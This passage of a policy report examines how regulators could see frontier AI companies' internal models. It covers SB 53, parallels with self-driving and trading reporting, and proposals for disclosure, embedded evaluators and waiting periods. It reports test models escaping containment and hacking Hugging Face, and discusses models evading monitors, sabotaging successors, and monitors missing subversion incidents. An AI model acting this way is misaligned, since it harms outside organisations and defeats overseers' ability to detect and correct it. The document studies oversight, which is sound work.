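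Regulators currently have less trouble knowing which companies to question than knowing what to ask about. The leading developers are famous, and New York's register will identify them formally. But neither New York nor California requires a list of internal models, and SB 53's reporting rules give the OES no express right to see the tests behind a summary. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the regulator has on-site inspectors with access to monitoring data.

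### What SB 53's first year produced

The OES does not have to publish its first annual report until January 2027, so there is no official count yet of incidents in the law's first year. In the best-known case involving internal models, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. The state considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). People learned of it because OpenAI announced it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these triggered the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

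This outcome is understandable given the definition of an incident. There were no reports that the hack had injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, and the state evidently did not think it met the test for deception either. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the hack better, if the Act covered the models at all.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

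Outsiders can check the documents that the law makes public. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported this as a possible violation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, and it remains an allegation. The group could notice a missing assessment because OpenAI had promised to publish it, but only the OES could notice if a company failed to send a confidential summary.

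The main study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in November. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The study calls the law "a critical first step", but concludes that California still needs to get enough information about serious incidents to the government, find better ways to evaluate models, and develop a response to AI that fully automates AI research. One of the study's writers now works at the OES and another at Anthropic, so some of them have a stake in the law.

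California is already moving towards more checking. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also recently signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

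The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. They include mandatory independent oversight, wider incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these proposals would presumably need new legislation.

### How much the law should ask for

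Supporters of light duties argue that lawmakers still know too little to write detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a rule made too early may lock in a bad policy, while one made too late may leave people exposed to serious risks. A law that mainly collects information is a reasonable response, provided the information is useful.

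Cost is a weaker argument against fuller reports, because it applies mostly to other duties, such as security. OpenAI has said that stronger security during training and testing is expensive and delays its research. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive who thought smaller competitors might struggle to afford the measures OpenAI was proposing. Writing up the results of tests a company has already run costs far less than adopting such measures.

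Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for caution, since even a confidential list of unreleased models and their scores could leak. But this is mainly a reason not to publish the information, and it does not explain why a regulator that already keeps the summaries secret should receive so little in them.

Critics of SB 53 worry most about verification. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. Reason Foundation, which favours a narrow law, worries that quarterly summaries will become a formality because companies will file them even when nothing has changed. Both concerns suggest that reports should contain fewer general statements and more facts that someone could check.

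### Federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the US government much deeper access than either state has. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The main penalty for not complying is a ban on deploying the model, but the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer. The ban would therefore do little to deter a company from refusing if it has no plans to release its model.

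The bill has not become law. In November 2026 Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had not created any meaningful oversight of AI. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Moses, a Justice Department task force is now targeting California's laws, among others. If the task force succeeded against SB 53, the OES could stop receiving quarterly summaries before it published its first report.

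## How mandatory reporting worked for self-driving cars and automated trading

SB 53 has not yet produced a public record, but American regulators have long required reports on two other kinds of automation that firms mostly run for themselves. Companies that test self-driving cars usually own and operate the cars, and trading firms rarely show anyone the algorithms that place their orders. Regulators have learned a good deal from the reports about what these systems did, but much less about how good they were.

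### Counting disengagements in California

In 2014 California began letting companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over. Until 2026 each company had to report its cars' self-driven miles and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. A disengagement is when the system switches off or a person takes over. The DMV published the reports, so anyone could divide miles by disengagements and rank the companies.

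Researchers could also study the causes companies gave for disengagements. In 2018 Subho Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois analysed reports covering 1.1 million miles and attributed 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning software that perceives the road and decides how to drive. The rankings were much less reliable because companies counted disengagements differently.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says companies had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the driver to take over immediately. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the state changed its rules, describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. If a driver took over out of caution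 because a delivery van was blocking the lane, the DMV's description would include this, but the Assembly's probably would not.

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the definition mattered. Apple reported one disengagement for every 1.1 miles, while Google's sister company Waymo reported one for every 11,000. But Apple had counted almost every takeover. From July it also listed "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a crash or a traffic violation, and had only about one every 2,000 miles. Apple's software may have improved during the year, but most of the difference between its two figures must come from what it counted.

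Companies also chose where to test. Kyle Vogt, a founder of General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, wrote in 2017 that its cars met about 270 emergency vehicles per 1,000 miles in San Francisco and about six in the suburbs of Phoenix. If the same software needed help once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles in a suburb, a company that did 90% of its 100,000 test miles in the city would have about 90 disengagements. A company that did 10% of them there would have about 15, and would appear about six times as good.

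Small disengagement counts also made the rankings less reliable. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles for 2018 and one every 18,050 miles for 2019, the best figure of any company. The 2019 figure came from only six disengagements, a count that could plausibly occur by chance if the true average were anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. That range includes Waymo's 13,219 for the same year.

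Cruise and Waymo said publicly in early 2020 that disengagements were a poor guide to how well a system drives. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to intervene less, which might be dangerous. Tesla mostly avoided the reports by classifying its system as driver assistance, which the rules did not cover.

The duty to report disengagements also ended when a company moved from testing to commercial service, so the reports contained little information about the most mature systems. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the Assembly's figures, while all companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the last reporting year.

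### What California collects now

California's DMV dropped disengagement reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The industry had opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more relevant to safety. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the replacements as reports on system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles travelled.

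Companies must report system failures monthly, defined as malfunctions that make the test driver take over, and give the time, the coordinates and a plain description of the cause. This definition should exclude routine takeovers, but the company still decides whether a malfunction was the reason. Hard braking leaves less room for judgement because it counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

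An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of these only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Many of those stops might not count as immobilisations even under the new rules, because the cars eventually finished their trips.

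Companies in commercial service must now also send their crash reports to the DMV in the federal format, even if the federal government stops requiring them. State officials can combine these reports with monthly mileage to calculate crash rates. Robotaxi companies still have separate duties to the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

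### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, chose to collect reports of crashes. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced its June 2021 order, and the agency amended it again in 2023 and 2025. The order covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving in certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant attention.

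Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report a crash if a vehicle needs towing. It must file these reports within five days of learning of the crash. Companies with automated driving systems must also report less serious crashes that damage property, unless the damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit theirs. Those reports are due by the 15th of the next month.

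The 2025 amendment removed a one-day reporting deadline and the requirement to report some categories of crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objected that the amendment did little about underreporting. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The agency expects companies to file about 9,600 reports a year, which will take them about 19,000 hours, or the work of about ten full-time employees.

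Outsiders can use these data to count crashes but usually can't calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report their fleet size or mileage. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85% of the driver-assistance reports. He thinks Tesla's systems also drive the most miles, so the share alone doesn't show that they are more dangerous.

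Several people and organisations asked NHTSA to collect more data, but it declined to add mileage. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. Outsiders therefore depend on companies to volunteer their mileage. In 2024 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo combined federal crash reports with 7.1 million miles of the company's driverless travel and calculated an injury-crash rate about 80% below a human benchmark. Nobody else could have checked that figure without Waymo's mileage.

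### Redacted, late and misleading reports

Companies may claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its driver-assistance narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. He still identified some of the fatal crashes by matching the time, city and car model with local news.

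The Washington Post sued for Tesla's records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge agreed that disclosing the accident narratives and version data would cause competitive harm, but did not yet agree that disclosing the data on driving conditions would. Competitive harm can therefore be a legal reason to withhold even an account of an accident on a public road.

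Tesla's robotaxis show how much outsiders can learn from crash narratives. By February 2026 outsiders could count 14 crashes in about eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). In May Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. In at least two, a remote human operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator had driven the car up a kerb and into a metal fence, which someone with only the crash count could have blamed on the software.

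Reports can also be late or misleading. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of Tesla's reports described crashes that were several months old. California took away Cruise's permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023 and the company was accused of pausing a video of the crash before the dragging. In both cases officials could compare the company's account with other information, even if that was only a date.

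Tesla's own safety statistics use a shorter time window than the order does. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators complained that Tesla attributes a crash to its system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. If the system makes a mistake and the driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, NHTSA's 30-second rule includes the crash, but Tesla's figures leave it out.

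Crash reports work fairly well for finding defects. The Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking after several such collisions, and closed the case when Cruise recalled its software. California's new braking reports should let officials notice the same problem before it causes a collision.

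### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share and futures indexes fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' values moments earlier. The share-trading regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint explanation almost five months later, on 30 September.

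No single record covered all the trades. Shares traded on about ten exchanges and many private venues, whose logs differed in format and content. Regulators often could not follow an order from one venue to another or see which customer had placed it. SEC staff had to collect and combine the logs before they could analyse the crash.

The joint report gave a large role to a fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as other traders' panic increased the volume. A complete log would have shown the sales speeding up, but investigators presumably had to ask the company or its broker for the rule behind them.

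### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers must report every order for US-listed shares and options, along with every change, cancellation, transfer and resulting trade. Each entry has a precise time, and a code links the order to a customer. Reports are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and only regulators can see them. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

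The database does not contain the algorithms, so regulators can see what an algorithm did and whom to ask about it, but not what it would do in new conditions. In 2015, the CFTC proposed letting officials inspect futures traders' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

The audit trail also leaves out futures, which the algorithm in the joint report was selling. It would also have left out the orders of Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with contributing to the crash by placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel.

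Critics have objected to the system's cost, threat to privacy and legal basis. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the industry would spend $2.4 billion to set it up and $1.7 billion a year after that. By 2025 the central database alone cost nearly $250 million a year. Critics also feared that hackers or officials could misuse a record of almost every American investor's trades. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to submit individuals' names, addresses and birth years.

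Investors sued in 2024, arguing that Congress had never authorised the database and that it was an unreasonable search. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the database, partly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass all of their costs to brokers. The ruling did not shut the database down, and firms were still reporting to it at the end of 2025 while the SEC reviewed its scope and cost.

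### Where the comparison with AI fails

A regulator can compare firms only if they count the same thing. An order to buy 100 shares means the same at every broker, so the SEC could put all orders in one database. Self-driving car companies each decided which disengagements were worth reporting, even though the state had chosen the measure. Work inside an AI company is similarly hard to count consistently. If developers had to report how often staff took over from an AI research assistant, one might count every edited line of code and another only abandoned projects. Developers could also lower their counts by giving the assistant easier work, much as a carmaker could by testing on quieter streets.

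Research also lacks a natural unit like the mile. A thousand experiments may be worth less than one good one, so takeovers per experiment would not be a meaningful rate.

Car crashes and trades involve people outside the company who can check its report. A crash may leave an injured person, a police record and a damaged car, and a trade has a buyer and a seller. When a model inside a company designs a better way to train its successor, nobody outside has a matching record. The hack of Hugging Face is an exception because it had an outside victim, and SB 53's incident reports are meant to cover roughly that kind of event if it is serious enough. Amazon's injury logs also depended on harm to people.

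California's public disengagement reports let anyone notice Baidu's sudden improvement, but they appeared up to 14 months after the events and gave companies a reason to make their figures look good. The audit trail gives regulators far more detail within a day, partly because firms' competitors can't read it. SB 53's quarterly summaries are also confidential but contain much less detail.

AI developers could keep a log as detailed as the audit trail, because staff usually reach a model through the company's own servers. Such a log would reveal research secrets, and it would be a more direct measure of how much staff used the model than of what the model could do. No single entry would show when AI had doubled the pace of research. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the overall speed-up at Anthropic, and a company could not report that speed-up within the five days allowed for reporting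 a crash.

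## Proposals for making internal AI use visible

A company could tell outsiders far more about its internal models than SB 53 requires. Several proposals published since 2025 would have companies report a fixed list of facts, and others would let outside evaluators work in their offices. A more radical proposal would make companies release a model before using it to build the next one. Researchers have also suggested checking companies' claims with cryptography or with monitoring equipment in their data centres.

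### Reports with set contents

AI companies' safety policies have focused on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this timing suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. An AI model, however, can do harm inside its developer's network before it has any customers, and it may already be a target for theft. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, proposed in April 2025 that companies report on a model before they use it internally.

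Charnock and colleagues suggest that such reports cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For capabilities, a company would give the model's scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research, and say whether the model is a variant of one the public can use. The company would also report how much of its internal inference (running models rather than training them) goes to the models that do sensitive research. This matters because a model can often do more when it gets more computing time per question.

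Rivals could also learn about a new training run from the same figure long before the release, and might speed up their own research if they saw a sudden shift towards internal use. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only a rough version and giving the details to regulators, or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. They would also have companies report new test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. But the tests are difficult to run reliably, and the best models may soon get nearly everything right.

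For usage, the company would report how long its models work without human direction, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If staff and models make 10,000 changes a month and experts review 90% of them, 1,000 go in without expert review. A company may not want to reveal how it organises its research, and it may fear bad publicity. A vague public summary addresses most of these concerns, but Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still dislike what it reads in the full report. Regulators would want the full report because it could reveal practices they object to.

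The safety heading covers monitors and other safeguards, including whether testers have tried to make the model consistently fool its monitors. Outsiders have some reason to ask, because Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from Alan Chan, the lead researcher on *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and his colleague Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". But a detailed answer could help an attacker, or a model with goals its developer did not intend, to get round the safeguards. A published answer might also end up in the training data of a later model.

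For governance, the company would list forbidden uses, such as letting a model change its own weights, and say roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. The public doesn't need their names, which would help a spy decide whom to approach.

The company supplies all of these answers, so it could still make them misleading. But a specific answer is easier to disprove than a general assurance. If the company says experts review 90% of changes and a leaked log shows 40%, outsiders know it misled them.

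### Measuring automated research

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics of AI R&D automation and its effects. They recommend reading several together because each can be misleading on its own.

The capital share of research spending is the part that goes to computing and other equipment instead of people. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If AI takes over more of the work, the company might spend $18 billion on computing and still spend $2 billion on researchers, which raises the share to 90%. But the share would rise just as much if the company ran bigger experiments, and it would fall if competition for researchers pushed up their pay. A company could also change the figure by valuing the stock it gives to staff differently.

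Outsiders already try to estimate how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, its own staff and its customers. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own share of all Claude use had risen to roughly a third, after staying below 10% between January and June, and more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments and internal use.

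These two figures allow a rough breakdown of the computing power. Customers get less than 30% of it and account for two-thirds of the use. If internal use needs as much computing power per unit as customers' use, it takes less than 15%, which leaves more than 55% for training and experiments. Internal use may well need more per unit, since staff have access to larger models. Anthropic could publish exact figures, but it would have some freedom in classifying the work, because one run can answer customers' questions and also produce training data for the next model.

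Chan and colleagues also suggest counting AI subversion incidents, cases where an AI system works against the people or controls overseeing it. A company can lower this count by watching less closely, and California's disengagement reports had a similar weakness. If one company's models cause 20 incidents in a month and its monitors catch 90% of them, it reports 18. If another company's models cause 50 but its monitors catch only 20%, it reports 10 and looks safer. A tester could correct for the missed incidents by secretly staging some and seeing what share the monitors catch. Dividing 18 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.2 gives the true counts of 20 and 50, provided that the staged incidents are about as hard to detect as real ones.

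For governments, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of several metrics, including all three of these, perhaps with only industry totals published. Totals protect companies less when few of them report. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the sum of its two rivals' figures.

### The security case for saying less

Whatever a company publishes about its internal models also reaches its rivals and foreign governments. Even one impressive test score can help them by suggesting that a line of research works, and it may persuade investors to pay for an attempt to match it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes unreleased models as both a great American advantage and a neglected vulnerability. A foreign intelligence service could use a full public account of such a model to identify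 what is worth stealing.

Redaction hides a firm's methods better than it hides the fact that a capability is possible. Mansfield's surveys of older industries suggest that rivals may eventually find out anyway, but a year's delay is worth a lot when models improve quickly.

These are strong reasons against publishing details, but weaker ones against showing them to a few outsiders under strict controls. An evaluator can test a model on the company's own computers, so nobody has to send the weights anywhere. Secrecy also doesn't make a company secure. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems after it delayed its next model and moved more staff to security. The article doesn't report how serious they were, but presumably at least some existed while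 outsiders knew nothing about them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier AI company. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

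Amodei's law would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check that the company's safety practices work as it describes. The government could also block internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. That power would affect even a company with no plans to release its model, unlike the ban in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Lifland (2026) supports all of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, although he expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable risk because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

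There is already evidence that evaluators with access find things a written report would miss. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways round the companies' safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

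Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that will hold back their competitors. In July 2026, before Amodei's first pacing essay, Trump administration adviser David Sacks warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that he was talking about closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which could make it harder for smaller competitors to release them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf responded to Amodei by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

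The cost of an audit does little to support the charge of regulatory capture, because any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford an audit. METR's assessment of Anthropic took just over half a person-year of work, plus some time from Anthropic's staff. The charge is more convincing when applied to the standards auditors would use. If Anthropic and OpenAI helped write them, a competitor with different safety methods might fail an audit without being more dangerous. Karpf's objection is also stronger against evaluators a company invites than against those a law imposes.

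Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, so California could presumably keep collecting its quarterly summaries. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) often criticises Anthropic but agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

How much outsiders learn from embedded evaluators depends on whom the evaluators may tell. If the company can redact what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic could with METR's report, the public learns little more than their verdict. Letting them also report privately to a regulator would give the government the evidence behind that verdict.

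### A wait before a model helps build its successor

The fourth part of Amodei's outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI models improves the next. After developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

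Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times took the short wait as a sign of commercial pressure on the company. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days absurdly short. If AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days.

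Lifland expects somewhat more from the proposal. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The pretraining delay makes a difference of only two or three days. These are the middle values of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model.

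A wait gives outsiders time to study a new model, though it reveals nothing by itself. METR's assessment took 79 days, so an equally thorough study of a new model could fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A 14-day wait would leave time for only a few tests.

The rule would be hard to police. Anthropic promised not to use a new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. It could still use the model for safety research, and a better tool for running experiments would help both kinds of work. A company might also avoid a new waiting period by making many small changes to a model, none significant enough to count. Someone with access to the company's records would have to check compliance.

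### Patel's amendment

Patel supports Amodei's 90-day wait but would change its terms so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. If a company finishes training a model on 1 January and needs two months to prepare the release, Amodei's wait ends on 1 April and Patel's ends on 30 May.

His argument has five main steps:

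1. Using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than letting the public use it.
2. A company that wants to use a model for this work safely must solve all the problems it would have to solve for a public release, and others besides.
3. If a company thinks a model is too dangerous for the public, it should therefore not use the model to build another.
4. Without a rule, companies will keep their best models further and further ahead of the ones they release.
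5. Public use would expose problems while there was still time to fix them, show governments what AI can do, and make it harder for one company to gain too much power.

The second step is the most doubtful. Patel's example is a monitor that can't tell when a model is helping someone make a bioweapon. The company could hardly trust that monitor to notice models planting hidden flaws in their successor. This argument is good when the danger comes from the model's behaviour.

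The argument is less convincing when the danger comes from users. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous instructions. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can vet its staff and watch what they do, so a model may be safe enough for them but too dangerous for millions of strangers. Mills reported that employees feared some unreleased models were unsafe to release. That fear supports Patel's conclusion only if the employees also doubted that the company could control the models internally, as some of them did.

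Ninety days on the market without incident would also be limited evidence of safety. AdamYedidia found most of the essay convincing but doubted this part. Ordinary customers don't give a model access to its successor's training data, so they would rarely see whether it would tamper with that data.

#### Why the gap may widen

Part of Patel's forecast about the gap between internal and public models is simple arithmetic. If internal models stay two months ahead, the gap grows from 2.5 points to 4.8 when progress speeds up from 15 points a year to 29.

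Patel also expects the delay to grow, because releasing a model takes staff time away from the next one, and that time becomes more valuable as research speeds up. Patel thinks AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two, and a company might then keep a model private to avoid a public or government backlash. Sales would also matter less, because a company could expect to earn much more by being the first to build AI far beyond human ability. Patel concludes from the leaked investment letter that AI companies already work mainly on improving AI and serve customers along the way.

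Delays may not grow soon. Delaney and colleagues estimate that internal-only periods had become shorter by April 2026. Developers also get much of the money they need for chips from customers, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who will notice if sales slow down. The incentives Patel describes would be strongest for a company that was close to automating its research and no longer needed the revenue. The capability gap is therefore more likely to grow than the delay.

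#### Theft, rivals and weaker versions

A company can release a model without publishing the weights by keeping it on its own servers. But serving the public usually takes more machines, including some owned by cloud companies, and each additional site must also be protected. Rivals can also distill a model once it is on sale, though a thief may want an internal model just as much.

Rivals could gain more by using the released model in their own research. A foreign company that ignored the rule could start on the first day, while the model's developer would have to wait another 90 days. Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research. But then outsiders could not test the ability that matters most for the speed of AI progress, and they would have evidence only of the minimum the model can do in other areas. Evaluators would still need an unrestricted version.

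Anthropic has already released weaker versions of models it considered dangerous. In Patel's example, the company could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complains that Anthropic just added some guardrails to a model it had called dangerous and started selling it. He regards this as the same publicity trick OpenAI used with GPT-2 in 2019. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the release shows that a company can sell a restricted version of a powerful model.

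A law would have to specify how weak the public version could be. Otherwise a company could release a small, slow version of its best model and start counting the 90 days. The law could require both versions to come from the same pretrained model and have evaluators compare the two versions' scores on permitted tasks. Regulators could start from the question about model variants in Charnock and colleagues' reports.

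A week before Patel's essay, Brinton proposed a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton thinks this would not slow AI enough by itself, but would leave companies' revenue largely intact and let the United States keep its lead over China. Because the rule sets no minimum time between a model's release and its internal use, outsiders would have no guaranteed time to study the model before it helped build the next one.

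### Proving which model did the work

All of these rules depend on knowing which model a company tested or used. A company could prove this without revealing the model. It would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If anyone changed the weights, the code would no longer match. With each answer, the company would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an inspector confirm, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer.

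*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) demonstrated such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Each proof took less than 15 minutes. That is fast enough to check a few important test results but far too slow to check every request a company's agents make, and frontier models are much larger.

An inspector could check a sample instead. If one request in a thousand went to a model still in its waiting period, a random sample of 5,000 requests would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one such request. The company would have to commit to its full log before the inspector chose the sample, because otherwise it could delete those requests. Even then, the proofs would cover only the requests in the log, so a company could run a better model on other machines and never record it.

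To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the machines as well. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the company's records account for 95% of them. The unexplained 5% equals 5,000 chips running the whole time. By Todd's estimate of ten AI workers per chip, those chips could run about 50,000 AI workers, so even a small gap in the records could hide a lot of research.

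In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a company's account of its training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would compare the copies with that account. The paper describes this system but does not demonstrate it. Satellite images and permits show the size of a site but not what its chips are computing. Until better technology is ready, an embedded evaluator who can read the server logs is probably the most practical check, though a company determined to cheat could keep some servers out of the logs.

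### Who would learn what

The proposals would help competitors, regulators and researchers to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Competitors | Regulators | Researchers | Proprietary cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short public reports | Learn the general direction of a company's work | Learn little more than the public | Get figures they can compare, if all companies use the same definitions | Low to moderate |
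| Detailed confidential reports | Learn nothing unless the reports leak | Get the company's own account of its models and safeguards | Get industry totals at most | Low |
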